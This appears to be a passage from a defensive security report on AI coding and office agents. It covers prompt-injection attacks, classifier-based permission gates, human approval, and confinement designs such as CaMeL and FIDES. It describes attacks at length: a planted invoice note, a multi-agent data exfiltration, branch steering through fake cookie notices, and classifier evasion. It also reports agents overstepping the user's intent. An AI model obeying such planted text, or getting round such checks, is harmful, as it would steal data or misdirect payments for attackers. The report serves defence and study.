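This fallback gives the decision to a person just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous. In the experiment, people approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked. But people may read approval prompts more carefully when they see them rarely, and the experiment didn't test that.

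In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second pass could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning for it to overwrite the code's shared history.

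In the same account, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test, supports that caution. It used tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's request unclear and found a miss rate significantly above 17%, particularly because edits to project files skip the classifier.

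### What approvals look like in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Their 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude presents before starting work is more telling. They probably reject plans mostly because they want something built differently, not because they suspect an attack. But they evidently read the plans, perhaps because a plan comes up once per task and concerns decisions they understand.

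*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. This helps attackers, because tasks that feel safe get less attention.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user had too little information to judge it. Some reports involved both problems. Even a more attentive user would have been unlikely to spot the danger when the prompt only named a script to run.

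The production data that favour auto mode are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Serious harm (at least 7 on a ten-point scale) that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

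The flagging could also produce such a gap. Suppose, using invented counts, that each mode had 63 harmful sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of them would be harmful. If it flagged 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they ran longer and set off more minor alerts, the rate would be 2.4% despite the same amount of harm. Grading a random sample of sessions from each mode would remove this problem, but only random assignment to modes would address differences between users.

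### The classifier as a target

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks attacking auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, including attempts to steal data. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tried a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

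Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied while making the changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the classifier had also started at 12% on the unseen set, the reported changes would leave it missing nearly 8% there (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Apollo had supplied. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so none of these figures is a miss rate for ordinary use.

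Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) gives no miss rates but explains some of the difficulties of using a classifier to block dangerous actions. A classifier that intervenes early blocks work that might never have caused harm, while one that waits has fewer chances to act. More context helps it judge an action but also gives an attacker more text through which to influence it. It is also unclear what counts as a user's authorisation when a task runs for days.

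As with the model itself, an attacker can practise against the classifier in private. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, for example, got the agent to run a malicious file. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the reported success rates come from very small samples: the main version worked in three of five attempts, and two variants worked in three and four of five. He adds that every step in the attack was reasonable by itself. A person approving one prompt at a time would therefore also have difficulty recognising the attack.

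This weakens the comparison between 89% and 13.6%. The dangerous commands in the experiment were not designed to get past the classifier, so they don't show how well it would do against an attacker who had prepared for it. People may do no better against such an attacker, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is so.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

Even reviewers who take the job seriously can miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

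In one task, the agent wrote code to total members' bills, but the code had a silent defect and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The table shows how far their checking got.

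| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two by other means. Laziness explains little of this, since participants made some extra effort in more than nine tasks out of ten. Most failures occurred because participants used checks that couldn't have found the fault, and a few because they misread a result that revealed it. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where the defect remained. A company therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

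Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

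A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, a security team that tests its reviewers with planted forgeries would have to do so often.

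The study had no attacker, and participants reviewed finished code instead of approving actions. They also had little to lose, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. But an attacker hiding a change would want it to pass the visible checks, as the silent defects did.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Websites often use designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a box already ticked to share their data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person overseeing an agent would catch these designs. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing eight others. Every task involved one of 16 manipulative designs. While watching, participants could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

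People avoided manipulation more often when overseeing an agent than when acting alone in ten of the 16 designs, equally often in four, and less often in two, according to the researchers' table. With a pre-ticked box, for example, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. Many people stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and did not necessarily recognise the manipulation. This is useful for security because a person can refuse an action that looks wrong without understanding the attack.

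Overseers also focused on what the agent was doing and paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One participant accepted the agent's purchase, then later looked at the website and thought the item might be the wrong size.

However, overseers were least reliable on the designs that the agent left to the user. When the researchers first tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers avoided the 11 that the agent had handled without help at least 91% of the time. They avoided the other five between 25% and 82% of the time, although on four of these they still did better than people working alone.

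Each percentage is based on a small sample, and newer agents may behave differently. Watching a recording is also easier in one respect than watching a live agent, because the viewer can pause it without interrupting the work.

### What the reviewer sees

Human approval may fail partly because the permission request shows the reviewer too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

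The researchers compared four designs that differed in what the prompt displayed. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions apiece.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
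| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and placed the user's restriction above it. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the data are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer to four points more. When a violation passed through several intermediate steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

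A better approval prompt also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have received no correct warning about the other 13.

Half of the requests in this study were hostile, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The tasks and people also differed, but the frequency of attacks probably contributed to the difference.

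People may approve an agent's excessive actions even when they see the relevant facts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group was asked about only ten actions, chosen by a model, and blocked 53.9%.

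The model had sent all seven excessive actions to the second group, and people then approved them 46% of the time. Some approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about a flight. But 41% let it read recent bank transactions that the task didn't require. When a classifier passes uncertain actions to a person, the check on those actions can be no stricter than that person. Auto mode avoids this by blocking such actions before it asks the person about them.

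### Where human review still adds security

Having a person approve every routine action adds almost no protection once a good classifier is in place. According to Anthropic's figures, the testers added 0.6 percentage points to the share of dangerous commands stopped, but the approval requests interrupted the user dozens of times.

Human review seems more worthwhile for the agent's plan, before work begins, and for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The building-supplies company could let its agent read contracts and draft replies while a classifier checks its actions, and have the clerk approve only large payments and changes to bank details. The software surrounding the agent should write the approval prompts, and the clerk should still call the supplier to confirm any new bank account.

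People might also review cases where a classifier's result is uncertain. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second pass cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged (about 8% of all harmless actions), along with about a tenth of the cases where Claude had overstepped. Asking people about only these cleared actions would take far fewer prompts than asking about every action. But people might not refuse the right ones, since Yan's participants often approved what the model had referred to them.

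No study here tested these arrangements with attacks as rare as they are in ordinary work. A useful trial would have employees do their own jobs for several weeks, with about one request in 1,000 containing a harmless simulated attack. The organisers would randomly assign some employees to approve every action, and others to approve only plans and irreversible actions, with the consequences spelled out. An independent body would pay for the trial and hire attackers who had practised against the classifier. It would also count the legitimate requests that people refused and measure the time they spent reviewing requests.

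The simulated attacks should be ones that the classifier is known to miss. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of those. The trial would need about 75 reviewers in each group, each shown one attack, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. If it used a general mix of attacks, the classifier would stop most of them before the reviewer made any difference, and each group would need about 5,000 people.

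The company would have good reason to keep the clerk's approval on large payments if selective review caught one in five of these attacks, but if it caught only one in 20, the clerk's time would be better used calling suppliers.

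## Whether agents can be confined and stay useful

A planted instruction that fools the model may also fool the clerk. Confinement limits what an agent can read, run, change or contact. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even when an attacker has fooled both the model and the clerk. But they also block legitimate work. Confinement consists largely of fixed rules, and the building-supplies company bought its agent to handle invoices that nobody could write fixed rules for.

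Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who acknowledge that their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks to protect against prompt injection. How much ability the company would give up depends on which limits it chooses.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

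- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule is broader than the trifecta because "change state" also covers actions that disclose nothing, such as redirecting a payment. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run on its own, so a person has to approve its actions or the company needs some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

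The invoice agent has all three. For a similar email assistant, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders. That wouldn't have stopped the timber merchant, who was a genuine supplier. If the company instead removed the agent's access to the contracts and the payment system, the agent could still ask suppliers for missing order numbers but couldn't check prices. The most useful option is to let the agent read everything and have the clerk approve each email and payment. Its safety then depends on the clerk's attention, and Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly.

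The rule applies to each session, so the company could also split the work between two. The first would read the email and pass only fixed fields to the second, which would start with an empty context, check the contract and prepare the payment. A false amount could still get through, so it is debatable whether the second session is free of untrusted input. If the agent carries notes between the sessions in its memory, the split achieves little.

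Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A more ambitious approach lets an agent use outside text without letting that text determine its actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores each piece of outside text under a name such as $VAR1, so the privileged model can request a summary of $VAR1 without receiving any of the text.

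Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that let untrusted text through would defeat its protection.

Google DeepMind researchers later found another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document as planned, but to the wrong address.

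The researchers' answer, published in 2025, was CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Applied to the invoice agent, it would go like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to process the merchant's latest invoice. The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the details, looks up the purchase order, and drafts a payment if the amounts match.
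2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the order number, amount and account number in a fixed format. If the invoice also asks for a competitor's contract, nothing happens, because the program has no step that fetches one.
4. The interpreter tags all three values as derived from the merchant's email.
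5. Before drafting the payment, the interpreter applies a policy that the company has written. The policy might require the account number to come from the company's own supplier list. This one came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the clerk.

The dual-model pattern alone would have protected the contract, but the agent would still have paid the false account. CaMeL also protects an agent in nearly the way a parameterised query protects a database, because its planner fixes the sequence of commands before any untrusted text arrives.

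This rigidity should also keep an agent from overstepping on its own. An agent that must commit to a plan at the start can't start using a manager's password it finds halfway through. But it also can't follow a procedure it finds in a contract, which is a serious loss when it handles irregular invoices.

### What the separation costs

Google DeepMind's paper claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", a set of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with 35 attack goals. It also said that prompt injection was not yet solved, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approval requests. Those results come from early 2025 models, and three later studies are a better guide to how much usefulness agents lose when confined.

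*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in October on teams of agents, using five models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compared its own design with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner must anticipate every window and pop-up without seeing them.

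| Test | Protection | Work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, professional tasks, average of five models | CaMeL on each agent, no policies | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks |
| The same, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 only | CaMeL on each agent, no policies | 13.4 points fewer |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | CaMeL with its policy checks on | About half as many tasks as with the checks off |
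| Foerster and colleagues, screen tasks, one attempt | Adapted CaMeL, no policies | 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected |
| The same, best of five attempts | Adapted CaMeL, no policies | 57% of those tasks |

Better models lose less, probably because they write better plans. Planning is difficult partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A company would have to do the same once for each of its own tools. The screen version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, so it would also cost more to run.

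The 57% figure is generous because it counts a task as done if any of five plans succeeded. To get this benefit, a company would need a way to tell which plan had worked, and it couldn't simply try all five for actions such as payments.

To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but almost all the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Judged by these attacks alone, a company using GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would complete noticeably less work if it added CaMeL, and would prevent few attacks or none.

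That calculation changes when the attacker can adapt. GPT-5.5 did far worse in *BrowseSafe++* once the attacker could revise each injection. CaMeL's protection against new actions doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so rewriting the email wouldn't add a step to the program. CaMeL's separation is therefore most useful to organisations that expect determined attackers.

Garby and colleagues' result is the most worrying for the invoice agent, because the check that would stop a payment to a false account halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. The other two studies were run without policies, so they don't measure this loss. The loss may be due more to CaMeL's design than to checking itself, since Garby and colleagues' own agent kept its checks on throughout and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without them. It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. However,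 one set of banking tasks is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

### Holes in the separation

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over a chat service. A record planted in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent's planner never received the record, but its program pasted the summary into an instruction for the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole text as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

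The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. With this change, no attack in their test succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The building-supplies company would need something similar if it split its agent into three.

Tracking can also fail inside one agent. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL marks a value as secret when secret information causes it to change, but not when secret information causes it to stay the same. A program can exploit this to reveal, for example, whether a bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL also retries after a blocked action, and each block reveals one yes-or-no fact, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries could extract a secret piece by piece. Both attacks are difficult, and a fraudster would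 probably try something simpler first, such as a forged invoice.

A policy that checks each action separately may miss a fault in the whole plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the entire program before any tool runs. The company could require that, on every path through the program, a telephone confirmation comes before any payment to a new account. If the planner omits that step, the checker rejects the plan and returns the path that broke the rule so the planner can try again. The check is deliberately cautious and will reject some safe plans.

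### Plainer limits

Other controls restrict the agent's surroundings without changing how it works. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports lessons from six months of agent testing by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Most of the agents were assistants that employees used through chat. The team repeatedly found the same four faults.

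Many agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. The invoice agent can't ignore suppliers' emails, but it can refuse chat messages from anyone except the finance staff.

Other agents could run any code, and a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and programs, limits the damage. Lists of approved commands give less protection than they appear to, because installing a package or running a project's tests can execute any code an attacker has put in the package or project. Even an agent that can only write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA recommends having the operating system block writes, except to a folder from which nothing can run.

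Agents with unrestricted outbound connections could send data anywhere or give an attacker direct access to the machine. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections except those to a short list of addresses. When one organisation did this, the red team had to work entirely through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

The agents could also read passwords and keys. Programmers often put a key in a program's environment variables to keep it off the disk, but an agent that can run commands can print them. Blocking outbound traffic didn't solve this, because the red team gradually coaxed agents into revealing keys in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends storing secrets where the agent can't reach them and using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for tasks that need one.

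NVIDIA's examples of suitable sandboxes are Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, and its own OpenShell. The security company Sophos warns in an SC Media guide that sandboxes are often off by default, as in Claude Code, and offer no protection when an agent misuses tools it legitimately needs.

The same guide describes a stricter way to handle credentials. A separate process holds the key and makes the request, while the agent only chooses from fixed actions and fills in their parameters. For the invoice agent, a payment tool could accept a supplier number and an order number and look up the bank account itself. The agent then could not name a new account, even if an email contained instructions to do so. Against this one danger, such a tool would protect as well as a CaMeL policy with far less overhead. The guide found no single project that provides the whole arrangement, so the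 company would have to build part of it.

A fixed payment tool doesn't protect the contracts, because the agent still writes free text to suppliers. Limiting outgoing email to known addresses wouldn't help either, since the merchant's address is one of them.

### Whether products have adopted it

Labels of the kind CaMeL uses could close that gap. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes giving each document a list of permitted readers, and giving anything the agent writes only the readers common to all its sources. Suppose the clerk and a competitor may read the competitor's contract, while the clerk and the merchant may read the merchant's email:

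{clerk, competitor} ∩ {clerk, merchant} = {clerk}

Once the agent has read both, the software won't let it write to the merchant without approval. This would stop the theft, and would also stop the agent from mentioning the competitor's discount in an attempt to be helpful. But it would also prevent the agent from asking the merchant for a missing order number, unless the company started a new session for each supplier or labelled text more finely.

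Microsoft has come closest to putting such a design into widely used products. In May 2026, it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, now included a system called FIDES. FIDES labels content, checks the labels before each tool call, and by default sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner choose one action at a time, which suits irregular work better. Foerster and colleagues found that a version of this approach used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on screen tasks, because the planner had to reprocess the whole history at every step.

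FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool, the software treats that tool's output as trusted and public, so failing to label the mailbox tool would remove the protection without warning. Microsoft and GitHub have also put experimental label checks into GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. These are also off by default and cover only some tools. They treat everything in a private code repository as trusted. By the same logic, a contract store would count as trusted even if suppliers could comment in it.

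Sophos's guide states that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and lists Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Microsoft's experiments are a slight exception, but ordinary users of those products still don't get the separation. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform takes a different approach. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, it checks each proposed action against the user's intent and against rules written in plain language. Such rules are easier to write than CaMeL's policies, but judging intent is less exact than checking where a value such as an account number came from.

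### How users loosen limits

A limit on an agent no longer protects anyone once the user removes it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. It adds that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Both groups had in effect removed the limit. Together they make up almost all the rule-writers if the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, or about half if they are shares of rule-writers.

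The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Also, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, and they cover permission prompts, not sandboxes. Someone who bypasses every prompt inside a tight sandbox with no secrets and no network may be quite safe, and Anthropic doesn't report how many users worked that way. Still, the pattern suggests that people first abandon the limits that interrupt them. Blocking the network or withholding a password interrupts users only when a task needs one of them, so users are more likely to keep those limits.

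Fewer interruptions are associated with more output. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Both figures come from the vendor. The comparison of users with non-users wasn't controlled, so keener programmers may have adopted auto mode sooner, and the number of code changes doesn't measure their value.

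Suppose the whole 25% is real and worth £100,000 a year to a company, and that a serious breach would cost £2 million. Looser limits would then pay off if they raised the yearly chance of such a breach by less than five percentage points. Nobody can calculate that increase, for the same reasons that nobody can calculate a breach rate. A company can more easily reduce the cost of a breach, by keeping customer records and payment keys away from the agent.

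Some of Anthropic's customers decide which agent actions to check based on the possible consequences. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action himself when the agent is changing live systems. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro and at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, do the same for messages to other people. In Meta's terms, they keep a person in charge of changing state and communicating externally, and no longer check the rest.

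### Attacks that stay inside the limits

An attacker who can't add a step to the agent's plan can still influence which of the planned steps it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, the agent's plan included closing any cookie notice, since many websites show one. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it, as its plan allowed, and landed on a site the attacker controlled. The researchers also tried two defences: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking another model for a second opinion. They found attacks that got past both.

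The invoice agent's plan might hold any disputed invoice and pay the others. A planted passage then only has to make the quarantined model return "no" when the program checks for a dispute. The payment goes to the right supplier and account, for an amount within the purchase order, so no policy on sources or accounts blocks it.

Signing an agent's records can expose later tampering, but not a claim that was false when the agent accepted it. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a Google demonstration in which software cryptographically signs each refund record. If somebody changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. But the software would also sign a false $10,000 claim if the agent had accepted it. Credentials have a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *Agent security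 in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

The company can still limit the damage a false statement can do. Suppose a supplier delivers half an order and bills for all of it. The invoice, purchase order and contract match, so the agent pays. A policy that also required a delivery record from the company's own warehouse would catch this, because the supplier can't write to that record. The agent would process each invoice a little more slowly and couldn't pay any without a delivery record.

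## What happens when an organisation cannot work without its agents

Access limits protect a company from what its agent might do, but they don't help if the agent stops working. An attacker who can't redirect a payment may still be able to stop all payments. They could flood the invoice agent's mailbox until it uses up the company's allowance with the model provider. They could also plant text that leads the agent to attempt forbidden actions, so that an action classifier like Claude Code's ends the unattended session. Most prompt injection tests would count that second attack as a failure because the attacker stole nothing.

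The harm depends on whether people can take over the agent's work. Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices a month and is unavailable for 19 days, during which about 190 invoices arrive. A clerk who can spare ten hours a week and needs 20 minutes per invoice would process about 81 of them, or 54 if lack of practice slows the clerk to 30 minutes each. These numbers are invented, but even a fully skilled clerk may be unable to keep up once the company has given them other work. A backlog also helps fraudsters, because a clerk with a hundred overdue invoices is less likely to phone a supplier about a changed bank account.

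Besides lacking time to take over the agent's work, staff may be out of practice or may not understand what the agent has produced. The company's backup may also depend on the same model provider as the agent it is meant to replace.

### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,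 so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Something other than AI might explain the result. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the heavier workload may be the cause.

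*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no significant loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm.

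| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors is firmer. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so a loss that large seems unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths.

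Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. An outage is more like the Polish case, because staff have to take over the day the agent stops, before they have had time to readjust.

Neither study involved security staff, but looking for a forged invoice is similar in that it requires spotting a rare problem among many normal items. The doctors in both studies kept performing every examination themselves, and the software only pointed out possible problems. A clerk whose agent processes every invoice doesn't get that practice and might lose more skill. Evidence is limited even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence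 of skill loss only in the Polish study.

### Programmers learning with AI

New staff may never acquire the skills they would need in an outage. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI chat assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks and scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest in debugging, probably because the group without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

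How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked only about concepts may have been more capable or curious to begin with.

The experiment measured about an hour of learning, not the loss of an established skill, and it used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users need to think less when using them, but they didn't test this. The result is still relevant to security because a team that finds its agent has produced faulty or tampered code has to debug it. The result is also contrary to the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works and whose fellowship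 programme supported Shen.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI help harms later work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a trial with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who used it to explain concepts. Giving an agent a whole task is much more like asking for a solution than asking for an explanation.

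### Work that nobody understands

A skilled clerk or programmer still has to know what the agent did. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students' memory of code they had just submitted. Of the 26 who worked without AI, 85% could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of the 29 who had AI help. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recall is a crude measure because programmers can reread code they have forgotten, but they may not have time to do so during an attack.

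Staff may never have been able to do some of the agents' work themselves. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. The survey doesn't show whether they can now maintain that work by hand, but their employer shouldn't assume they can.

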